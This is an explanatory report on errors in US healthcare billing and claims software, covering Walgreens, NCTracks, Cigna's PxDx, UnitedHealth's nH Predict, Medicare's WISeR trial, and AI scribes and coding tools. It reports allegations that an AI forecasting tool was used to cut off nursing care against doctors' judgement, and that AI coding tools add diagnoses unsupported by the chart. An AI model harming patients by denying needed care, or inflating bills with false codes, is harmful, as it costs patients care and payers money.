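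The $106.8 million in the headlines includes $9 million that Walgreens paid under a second Department of Justice *Settlement Agreement*. It covers drugs, equipment and supplies that Walgreens allegedly billed to Medicare Part B between 2009 and 2015 but never dispensed. Andrew Bustos, a former district pharmacy supervisor, sued over this billing in September 2015, nine years before the settlement. The agreement does not identify a software fault, so only the other $97.8 million can clearly be attributed to the missing reversal.

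In the original version of the Department of Justice's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay $106.8M to Resolve Allegations It Billed the Government*, officials alleged that Walgreens had put the uncollected drugs back on the shelf, sold them to other customers and collected payment twice. The Department of Justice removed this widely reported allegation in February 2025 because it was not in the settlement agreement.

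### A release before testing was complete

States run their own Medicaid claims systems. On 1 July 2013, North Carolina replaced its 1988 system with NCTracks, which Computer Sciences Corporation built under a $484 million contract. NCTracks was to pay more than $12 billion a year for the care of about 1.5 million people.

Six weeks before the launch, the state auditor warned that the system was not ready. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *NCTracks (MMIS Replacement)* (2013) reports that the state health department had not run 285 of its 834 planned tests of critical functions, including some for medical and pharmacy claims, by the end of the main testing phase in March. The department had ranked its tests by importance because it could not finish them all, but the testers told the auditors they did not know about the ranking. The department also had no formal criteria for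 deciding whether the system was ready. Maximus, the company that was supposed to verify the testing independently, relied on other contractors' reports of the results.

The health department replied that it had dealt with the risks or was dealing with them, and it still had some months after March to run more tests. It launched the system on the planned date with approval from CMS, which also oversees Medicaid. The auditor later pointed out that CMS had relied on information from the department.

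The Associated Press (2015) reported that the system failed to pay scores of doctors and hospitals for months afterwards. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *NCTracks* (2013), a second audit, counted 3,273 reported defects by 5 November, of which 637 were still open. The department had classed 71 percent of them as "high" severity, a category that includes wrong payment amounts and statuses as well as missing functions.

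These totals do not show how many payments were wrong, because one defect could delay thousands of claims while another might affect none. Of the 203 defects classed as "critical", 102 were duplicates, old issues or functions working as designed. The total understates how serious the other 101 were, because 71 of them took more than four days to fix.

The health department argued that the number of defects was low for such a large program. It calculated 0.19 defects per function point, a standard unit of software size, compared with an industry average of 1.67 for projects this large. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor replied that the ratio does not account for the severity of the defects. The ratio also does not measure how many claims the system paid wrongly or late.

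The auditors also found that 12 of 14 changes to NCTracks required by law or regulation had missed their deadlines, including a new pricing rule for rehabilitation and several edits for pharmacy claims. The department had planned updates for October 2013 and January 2014 but abandoned that schedule to concentrate on defects. As a result, NCTracks could process a claim as designed and still get it wrong under the current rules.

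The new system did correct at least one old error, though. When a patient has both Medicare and Medicaid, Medicare pays first and Medicaid may pay part of what is left. A lawyer's post on JD Supra quotes the health department as admitting that the old system could only estimate Medicaid's part and sometimes paid too much. NCTracks began to calculate it more precisely in October 2013, so some providers whose payments then fell may have been getting the right amount for the first time. A tester who assumed the old system's payments were right would have marked these correct amounts as errors.

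A year after the launch, state officials told WRAL, a local broadcaster, that NCTracks was working well, while some providers said they still had trouble getting paid. CMS later certified that the system met federal requirements for accurate and timely payment. The state announced in *DHHS' NCTracks Earns Certification From Federal Government*, published by Eastern North Carolina Now, that certification was worth about $19 million in extra federal money.

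Given the auditor's warning, incomplete testing is the most likely explanation for the bad start, but neither audit links specific unpaid claims to specific tests that the department skipped. The auditor also acknowledged that no amount of good testing could have predicted every problem in a system this complex.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Main cause | Who lost money | Duration | Who raised it |
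|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra (alleged) | Default set for revenue | Medicare, and patients who owed a share | About eight years with a single debridement option | Nursing homes and patients complained to the company; federal investigators sent a subpoena in 2018 |
| Walgreens | Missing reversal | Federal and state programmes | About seven years | A former manager, then the company's compliance staff |
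| NCTracks | Release before testing was complete | Doctors and hospitals | Months for the worst delays | State auditors before the launch, providers after it |

The overpayments, like those under Medicare's transfer policy, lasted for years, whereas North Carolina logged more than 1,100 defects in about the first month of NCTracks.

The causes also call for different remedies. More testing before release could have caught many of the faults in NCTracks, and a long enough test could have caught the one at Walgreens. If the government is right, Vohra's debridement default did what the company's owner wanted, so testing would have done little about it. To catch that kind of fault, someone outside the company has to compare the bill with the care given, which the photographs made possible.

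These cases don't show how often billing systems fail, because enforcement records include only the failures that someone detected and chose to pursue. Official priorities and private incentives both influence those choices. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ and HHS Cracking Down on Alleged Wound Care Fraud* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Vohra settlement as part of a wider federal campaign against wound-care billing, alongside a $309 million settlement with a company that marketed wound grafts. Whistleblowers can earn a share of what the government recovers, which was $14.9 million in Turck's suit. Patients and private insurers who lose money to the same kind of fault may have no insider to report it.

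The sums also can't be used to estimate an error rate. Vohra's $45 million is a negotiated figure, most of Walgreens' $97.8 million is a refund, and North Carolina's auditors counted defects instead of dollars. The closest figure to an error rate is the 30.85 percent that Vohra's expert found, which applies to one kind of charge at one company.

CMS's yearly random sample of Medicare claims avoids this selection problem, but its published categories, such as missing documentation, do not separate software errors from human ones. The reviewers also judge each claim from the provider's own records, so they may well count a payment as proper if software wrote a false but complete procedure note.

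## What has gone wrong when insurers automate denials and payment cuts?

Medicare's auditors look mostly for payments that should not have been made. Insurers' software can make the opposite mistake and withhold money the insurer owes. A patient or doctor then bears the loss, usually one bill at a time, and nobody corrects it unless that person appeals. Much of the public argument about these tools therefore relies on appeal results, which are a poor guide to how often the tools are wrong.

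### Denial by list: Cigna's PxDx

In 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor with persistent bone pain, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill because it said the test was "not medically necessary". The denial letter had the signature of a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims.

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, traced the refusal to a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Software compared the codes on a claim with this list. If the diagnosis did not match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who could sign a batch without opening any patient's file. A former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a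 time."

Matching diagnosis codes against a list was not unusual, since Medicare's coverage edits do it too. The dispute is mainly about the doctor's signature, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal Cigna records, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cheryl Dopke, the medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter, denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

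Cigna's system made it worthwhile to deny small claims. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014, the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing each claim individually would probably have cost more than that. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

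Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not stop anyone from getting care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said the list identified unneeded or harmful care that Cigna had a right not to pay for, and that reviewing each rejection by hand would add to the cost of medicine.

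The nerve test fits poorly with Cigna's explanation, because the company was already paying every claim for it without review, so the list could not have made approval much faster. But nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx approved, so the 300,000 denials can't be converted into a denial rate. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many denials were wrong, either. If a list is medically sound and the codes contain everything that matters, a doctor who spends an hour on the chart will reach the same answer.

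In van Terheyden's case, the codes left out relevant information. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he was deficient. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

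### A forecast that may have become a limit: nH Predict

PxDx mostly affected bills of a few hundred dollars for care that patients had already received, while the dispute over nH Predict concerns weeks of nursing care that patients still need. nH Predict comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. It forecasts how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says it began using the tool for its Medicare Advantage members in July 2019.

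Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company let the forecast override doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early. When a Medicare Advantage plan ends coverage of a nursing stay, it sends the patient a notice, usually at least two days ahead. The patient must then leave, pay privately or appeal.

An accurate forecast of the average stay can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose a model correctly predicts that patients similar to a woman with a broken hip need 17 days of care on average. Some will need 12 days and others 25, so an insurer that stops paying for everyone after 17 days will cut off many people who still need care. The effect on patients therefore depends heavily on how freely staff can depart from the forecast. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the health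 news site STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth managers told clinical staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the projected days, or less than five hours for a 20-day forecast.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage, and in court it has called the plaintiffs' account a "faulty premise". Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, who called the tool "a guide" that helps families and providers plan care and said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. UnitedHealth also submitted evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute-care hospitals, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary.

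According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' allegation, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as a model, and any of these could have raised the rate. A higher rate also doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong.

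The lawsuit may never establish how accurate the tool is. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He allowed the contract claims to continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The central question is therefore who made those decisions. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's design and purpose, the incentives of the staff who used it and the company's internal AI review board. She did not require the company to hand over the tool's data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, which outsiders would need to test the tool.

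No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In August 2026, the two sides argued over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs say one measure of their loss is how much members overpaid for their insurance. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), they have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

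Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, has faced a similar lawsuit in Kentucky since December 2023. Its members also allege that it used nH Predict to override their doctors. Humana has said that people remain involved whenever it uses AI and that its coverage decisions follow medical judgement and Medicare's guidelines.

### Why a 90 percent reversal rate is not a 90 percent error rate

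The original complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, because patients who appealed its denials won more than 90 percent of the time. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, made a similar argument about PxDx in a letter that ProPublica reported in 2023. She cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for denied prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment). If Cigna's commercial plans had similar rates, she wrote, PxDx was probably making patients pay for care that Cigna should have covered.

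These figures describe only the denials that someone appealed. The error rate for all denials also depends on the rest:

error rate = share appealed × share of those that were wrong + share not appealed × share of those that were wrong

The reversal rate on appeal is not enough alone to determine how many of an insurer's denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and 90 appeals succeed, for a reversal rate of 90 percent. Assume every appeal was decided correctly. If 5 percent of the 900 unappealed denials were also wrong, that adds 45 errors, for a total of 135, or 13.5 percent of all denials. If 60 percent were wrong, that adds 540 errors, for a total of 630, or 63 percent.

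According to a headline linked in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026), Medicare Advantage plans issued 4.1 million denials in 2024, patients and doctors appealed one in ten of them, and four in five of those appeals succeeded. That means roughly 410,000 appeals and 328,000 reversals. If the appeals were decided correctly, between 8 and 98 percent of all the denials were wrong. The range is so wide because nobody re-examined the other 3.7 million or so.

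The reversal rate may not apply to those 3.7 million, because the people who appeal probably aren't typical. Patients with a strong case and a helpful doctor are more likely to appeal, which would make the rate too high as an estimate for everyone. But some of the people with the best cases are too ill to appeal, or have already left the nursing facility because they could not afford to stay.

A reversal on appeal does not always mean that the denial was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and supplied it on appeal, or the insurer may have given in because the claim was too small to fight over. A failed appeal does not prove that the denial was right, either. Van Terheyden lost his first appeal and won his second over the same blood test.

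Patients have historically appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims and lost more than half of those appeals, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. An insurer can't use its wins in those few appeals to show that the denials patients didn't appeal were correct.

Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed, and independent reviewers to read the charts. The health department's inspector general did this for 15 large Medicare Advantage companies, using denials from one week of June 2019. It reported in 2022 that 13 percent of denied prior authorisation requests and 18 percent of denied payments had met Medicare's coverage rules. Those shares are far below the usual reversal rates, but they still represent many patients. The inspector general did not separate denials that involved algorithms from the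 rest. Nobody has published a comparable sample for PxDx or nH Predict, so their error rates are unknown.

### Automatic downcoding of office visits

An insurer can also accept a claim and pay less for it. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically reduced many level 4 and 5 visits, the two highest levels, by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* (2026), an article for medical coders, reports this, citing a policy brief by Dai, Kvedar and Polsky in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. Aetna Better Health has applied similar reviews.

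A claim contains codes, not the doctor's note, so the software often lacks the facts that justify the level. In the first section, the woman with diabetes and high blood pressure had a level 4 visit partly because her doctor changed a prescription. The claim would show her diagnoses but not the prescription change. If she had private insurance with a rule like Cigna's, the software might reduce the visit to level 3. Her doctor would then have to send the note and ask the insurer to restore level 4.

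Physicians' organisations, including the California Medical Association, have objected to Cigna's policy, mainly arguing that codes alone cannot show how complex a visit was and that doctors must do extra paperwork to receive what they have already earned. Insurers point to the rise in coding intensity, which they partly blame on AI documentation tools. But a hospital manager quoted in *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) suggests that earlier records understated how ill patients were.

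Even if insurers are right about the general rise in visit levels, that trend does not show which visits doctors coded too high. Suppose the software lowers 100 visits by one level, and 40 of them were one level too high. It corrects those 40 and underpays the other 60. Its accuracy depends on how well it picks out the visits that were coded too high.

Appeals would be a particularly weak test here because the sums are small. Suppose a level 4 visit pays $130, a level 3 visit pays $95, and an appeal costs the clinic $25 in staff time. If the clinic expects to win half its appeals, each one brings in an average of $17.50, so the clinic loses money by appealing even though many of its claims are sound. A patient who owes 20 percent of the price saves $7 when the insurer cuts the level, and has no reason to object. A low number of appeals could therefore mean that the cuts were accurate or that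 doctors had given up. To tell the difference, independent coders would have to grade a random sample of the reduced visits from the notes, without knowing which level the doctor billed or the insurer paid.

### Medicare's own trial

Before 2026, doctors rarely needed advance approval to treat patients with traditional Medicare. That changed in January in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), the trial mentioned in the first section. It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including steroid injections into the spine for back pain, and is due to run until the end of 2031.

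In each state, one technology company reviews doctors' requests for approval. If a doctor treats a patient without requesting approval first, the claim goes through a review before Medicare pays. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a human clinician must review every denial.

The companies' share of the savings can reach 20 percent, according to Terzo, and CMS calculates it on requests that do not lead to a paid claim. Medicare pays its regular contractors based on what their reviews cost, according to the Congressional Record (2026). To guard against unjustified denials, CMS added rules under which a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal and earns less if it scores badly on quality.

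Both safeguards look weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the trial and found that low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 percent. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), nobody can appeal a refused request until the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. To appeal a refused injection, a patient must first find a doctor willing to give it without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If the injection is never given, the patient cannot appeal, and the company can still be paid for the saving.

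Many of the early problems were delays. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about them. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for up to 23 days, although it was supposed to make an initial decision within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a late start and said its technical problems had not affected the clinical reviews.

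In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, said he spent 10 hours on the road over two trips to get one spinal injection because nobody had warned him about Medicare's new approval requirement. In an April survey by the Washington State Hospital Association, hospitals said approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they had previously completed in about two. Only 16 hospitals took part, and the association represents hospitals that have to do the extra paperwork. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* attributes some of the delays to a faulty portal in Ohio and billing mismatches in Arizona, not to the AI.

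The approval figures are hard to interpret. In Texas, the reviewing company initially approved about 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent were approved after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed at first, which suggests the human review mattered but does not show whether their final decisions were right. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage is 92 percent. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said some difference was to be expected at the start. Brian Covino, chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which reviews the Texas requests, said approvals should rise as doctors learned what to submit. A lower rate is also less surprising for services that CMS chose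 because it suspected misuse.

Ohio's approvals may be even less informative. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handles Ohio's requests, told CMS that its software was not fully tested and that the company would automatically approve every request until it finished the work.

Sources also disagree on the number of denials. EFF counts more than 20,000 by two companies in the first three months, while Terzo, writing about the same release of records, gives 5,944 by two companies. Neither count shows how many of the denied services patients needed. EFF also reports that Virtix, the company for Washington, denied more requests than it approved.

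The best evidence so far concerns how much care patients received. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study in the medical journal JAMA that compared health records from the six trial states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in those states had 15 percent fewer spinal steroid injections than expected from the trend elsewhere, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other services in the study. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

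Unlike the denial counts, that comparison includes patients whose doctors never sent a request. But Hannah Neprash, the study's lead author, said the researchers could not yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". If most of it was necessary, Medicare has saved money by leaving people in pain rather than by cutting waste as CMS intended.

No accuracy data for the companies' AI are public. EFF asked CMS for any tests of accuracy, bias or hallucinations (statements that an AI system has made up). CMS is still releasing records, but EFF's list of those released so far includes no such tests. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS for each state's approval, denial and appeal rates. Those figures would make the trial easier to follow, but establishing how often the companies were right would require a review of charts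 from a random sample of decisions, including approvals.

Congress may end the trial first. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have sent Congress the notice that launched WISeR before it took effect. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. A House committee had already approved a spending bill that would defund the trial, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that has kept WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

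## Do AI note-writing and coding tools raise bills, and is the rise an error?

Insurers defend their automatic cuts partly by arguing that hospitals and doctors now use AI that makes patients look sicker on paper. The severity of illness recorded in billing codes has risen, and in the best comparison so far, doctors who adopted an ambient scribe increased their weekly billing by about 6 percent relative to colleagues who did not. It is much harder to tell whether the higher bills are wrong, because a claim for a condition that coders used to overlook looks the same as a claim for a condition the patient never had.

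### How the tools raise a bill

An ambient scribe can raise a visit level without suggesting any code. A hurried doctor who sees the woman with diabetes and high blood pressure might write only "diabetes stable, recheck in three months" and bill the visit at level 3. A scribe's note, based on a recording of the whole conversation, will also include her blood pressure and the changed prescription, which support level 4 for the same work.

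Chart-scanning tools mostly affect bills for hospital stays. They search lab results, problem lists and notes for uncoded secondary diagnoses, and adding just one can move a stay to a higher complication tier.

In Medicare Advantage, extra diagnoses also raise a patient's risk score, which helps set what Medicare pays the plan. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) explain in *Policy brief* that this money goes to the insurer first, and doctors benefit only if their contracts give them a share. Insurers therefore gain from longer lists of diagnoses in Medicare Advantage but lose from them in other markets.

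Companies that sell these tools advertise the extra revenue. Dai and colleagues collected several such reports, including one from Riverside Health in Virginia, where the measured value of physicians' work rose 11 percent. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses recorded per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Vendors and their customers choose which results to publish, so these figures probably overstate the typical effect.

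A higher bill can mean different things. Suppose a blood test finds that the man with pneumonia has low sodium. A code for low sodium moves his stay from DRG 195 to DRG 194 and adds $1,493 at the illustrative prices in the first section. The official guidelines allow a secondary diagnosis only if staff evaluated, investigated or treated the condition, or if it lengthened the stay or required more nursing. An abnormal lab value is not enough unless the doctor records that it matters.

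| Reading of the higher bill | What happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected undercoding | The doctor limited his fluids and retested him daily, which coders used to miss | The old bills were too low |
| Permitted but costlier coding | The doctor noted mildly low sodium and ordered one repeat test, which was normal | The bill follows the rules, but the payer pays more for almost the same care |
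| False coding | The tool found one low value that the doctor had not considered important | The new bill is too high |

The payer receives the same claim in all three cases.

### What insurers found in hospital claims

The most detailed case against the tools comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), a federation of insurers that pay these bills. In March 2026, it published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by its data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. The analysis used claims for privately insured hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025. It included only DRG families with more than one tier and counted a stay as "complex" if it fell into a tier for complications (CC or MCC).

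They then ranked the hospitals by how much their share of complex stays had grown and compared the top tenth with the rest. To check whether care had changed too, they counted how many mothers giving birth had a code for acute anaemia from blood loss, which can raise the DRG tier, and how many received a blood transfusion. For this part they instead split the hospitals by whether the share of mothers with the anaemia code had grown by more than 30 percent.

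| Measure | Hospitals | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex stays | Top tenth by growth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays | All others | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Anaemia code after birth | High growth in this code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Anaemia code after birth | Others | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion after birth | High growth in the anaemia code | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusion after birth | Others | 1.1% | 1.1% |

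In the high-growth hospitals, the anaemia code became three times as common, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Wennberg and colleagues concluded that the hospitals were coding more severe illness without treating it.

One Blue Cross insurer also read charts. It chose a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex coding in the country. The share of mothers there with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9 percent in 2022 to 23.5 percent in 2024. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the condition.

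### Does the pattern point to AI?

The comparison between the top tenth and the rest is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected the top tenth for its growth. Hospitals change their coding for many reasons, such as a new coding manager, a merger or a new surgical unit, so the top tenth of any large group ranked by growth will show a large jump, whatever the cause.

The researchers also did not know which hospitals used AI, so they relied on national surveys and on press releases from vendors and hospitals. In one 2024 survey, nearly 33 percent of US hospitals reported using generative AI. In another survey, of 43 non-profit hospitals, 60 percent were testing or had deployed ambient listening, and 45 percent were testing or had deployed autonomous coding. If the tools were that common, simply having them cannot explain why coding grew so much faster in one tenth of hospitals,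 although unusually aggressive use might.

The timing also does not fully match the AI explanation. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before hospitals used much AI. But in the top tenth, the share of complex stays had already risen by 3.5 points by early 2023 and by 7.4 points, more than half of the total increase, by the end of that year. Coding intensity was rising long before generative AI. The researchers cite a study that found more stays coded with major complications between 2012 and 2016, and the health department's inspector general found a similar trend in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

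Another weakness of the transfusion figures is that the researchers counted no other treatment. Doctors treat many cases of anaemia after birth with iron tablets or an iron infusion and keep transfusions for the more serious ones. Even in the hospitals without rapid growth, 8.2 percent of mothers had the anaemia code in early 2025 and 1.1 percent had a transfusion, so at most about 13 percent of the coded patients could have received one.

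The added cases seem to have been milder. In 2022, the high-growth hospitals gave one transfusion for every five mothers with the anaemia code. If that ratio had held when 12.3 percent of mothers had the code, about 2.5 percent of mothers would have had transfusions, twice the actual share. But mild anaemia can be a correct diagnosis, so this fits all three readings in the table above.

Some of the increase may have been catching up. The high-growth hospitals started with about half the anaemia rate of the others, which could mean that they had been missing cases. Half of the increase, from 4.0 to 8.2 percent, would have brought them level. The other half left their rate 50 percent higher than the other hospitals', which catching up can explain only if their patients were different or the other hospitals were still missing cases.

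The audit is the best evidence of false coding because the insurer compared the codes with the charts. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7 percent of births in that hospital system met the criteria in 2024, although 23.5 percent had the code. However, the insurer deliberately chose an extreme case, and its account does not include the number of charts it read or the criteria it used. The result cannot be applied to other hospitals, and it does not show whether software suggested the diagnosis.

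Under the coding guidelines, coders should rely on the doctor's statement that a condition exists, without testing it against clinical criteria. If a doctor accepted a prompt and wrote "acute blood loss anaemia" in the chart, a coder could follow the guidelines and still produce a code that the insurer's obstetrician would reject. The mistake would be in the diagnosis, so a better coding program would not catch it.

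### How the insurers reached their cost estimates

To estimate the cost, Wennberg and colleagues calculated what insurers would have paid if the mix of complex and simple stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level. Suppose complex stays cost $15,000 and simple ones $10,000, and that the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50 to 54 percent. The 40 extra complex stays add $200,000. This method excludes general price rises, but it attributes every added complex stay to coding, even when the patient really was sicker.

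By this method, coding intensity accounted for about 20 percent of the increase in inpatient spending between 2023 and 2024. Since spending rose about 9 percent per member, coding added roughly 1.8 percentage points. The researchers attribute this added spending to coding "without a corresponding increase in care provided", but they report a check on care only for births.

The association's press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher…*, went beyond the analysis. It put the nationwide spending that "may be tied to" AI coding at about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The researchers had analysed only inpatient claims, so their work does not support the larger outpatient figure. Some news coverage then dropped the caution. HFMA (2026), for example, reported that AI coding "drove" $2.3 billion in spending.

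The researchers put the cost of the anaemia codes at $22 million over the period they studied, but the association's article *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for a single year.

In September 2026, BCBSA published a new estimate that more complex inpatient care cost Blue Cross companies an extra $942 million in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). About $653 million of that came from secondary conditions. The companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $10 per member over two years. It should not be added to the March figures, because the two cover different periods and populations and may include some of the same spending.

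The main example this time was major bowel surgery. Between early 2023 and late 2025, codes for partial intestinal blockage rose 55 percent and codes for excess acid in the body rose 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, again without more transfusions. The percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 55 percent rise could be from 2 to 3.1 patients in 100 or from 20 to 31.

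BCBSA attributes the rise to AI partly because more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools over the same period. It also says that some of these diagnoses can come from a single lab value, which a program can easily find. Both points make AI a plausible cause but do not show how much of the $942 million it caused. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a summary of the release and of CNBC's reporting on it, notes that the association did not establish that any particular diagnosis was improper.

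BCBSA's own staff are more cautious than the headlines. Luke Chalker, its senior vice president for product and data science, told CNBC that "multiple factors" contribute to coding intensity and that AI plays a role. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would start coding differently. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports that she accepted that some of the change may be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely.

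### The hospitals' and vendors' replies

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (August 2026) argues that hospital patients really are sicker, because the population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. The association also says that changes in coding guidelines have led doctors to report more specific diagnoses, and that people still check the codes AI suggests.

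These explanations are plausible for hospitals in general but less so for births. Births have not moved to outpatient clinics in large numbers, and an ageing population would change the health of privately insured mothers very little in three years. The explanations also don't show why anaemia codes tripled in some hospitals and barely changed in others.

One of the association's main statistics is circular. The association reports that the hospital case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose by about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024. But the index is normally the average weight of the DRGs that hospitals bill, so it also rises when hospitals code the same patients more intensively. The index therefore cannot show whether patients or coding changed.

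The American Hospital Association also accuses insurers of hypocrisy because some automatically reduce doctors' bills while telling Medicare that their own members are sicker. It cites MedPAC's finding that coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. This is a good reason to distrust insurers' motives, but it is irrelevant to whether the hospitals' codes are correct.

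Companies that make the tools say they are correcting years of poor documentation, and they blame the billing system for the cost, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). Nabla, a scribe company, describes how poor documentation leads to undercoding in *what better documentation reveals about e m coding*. A doctor with a rushed, incomplete note is unsure whether it justifies the higher billing level and chooses the lower one to be safe. This is a believable explanation for why some bills were too low, but Nabla profits if hospitals accept it.

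Vanessa Moldovan, who works on billing strategy at the automation software company Magical, told CNBC that she opposes fully autonomous coding. A wrong diagnosis can become part of a patient's medical record, and she fears that people trust AI-generated information too much.

Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and that hospitals had previously missed them. Others, he said, "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment.

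### Do scribes raise the price of office visits?

Two studies of office visits differ in that the later one has a proper comparison group and the earlier, often-quoted one does not. The earlier study, *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, by the healthcare analytics company Trilliant Health, examined claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of returning patients' visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points in each system. For new patients, the share rose by 12 to 20 points, reaching 80 percent in one system.

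Most of that period came before scribes were widespread. The rules for choosing a visit level also changed in January 2021. Doctors could now justify a higher level by the complexity of their decisions or by total time, without documenting a detailed history and examination. The same visit could therefore qualify for a higher code in 2021 than in 2018. Trilliant Health found further increases between 2021 and 2024, but doctors may have taken several years to adjust to the new rules.

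Visit levels were also rising elsewhere. In an earlier analysis, the company found that the most common level 4 code, 99214, grew from 38.5 to 45.0 percent of visits in physicians' offices nationwide between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is inexact because these figures cover one code and a slightly shorter period, but they make the increases in the six systems look less unusual.

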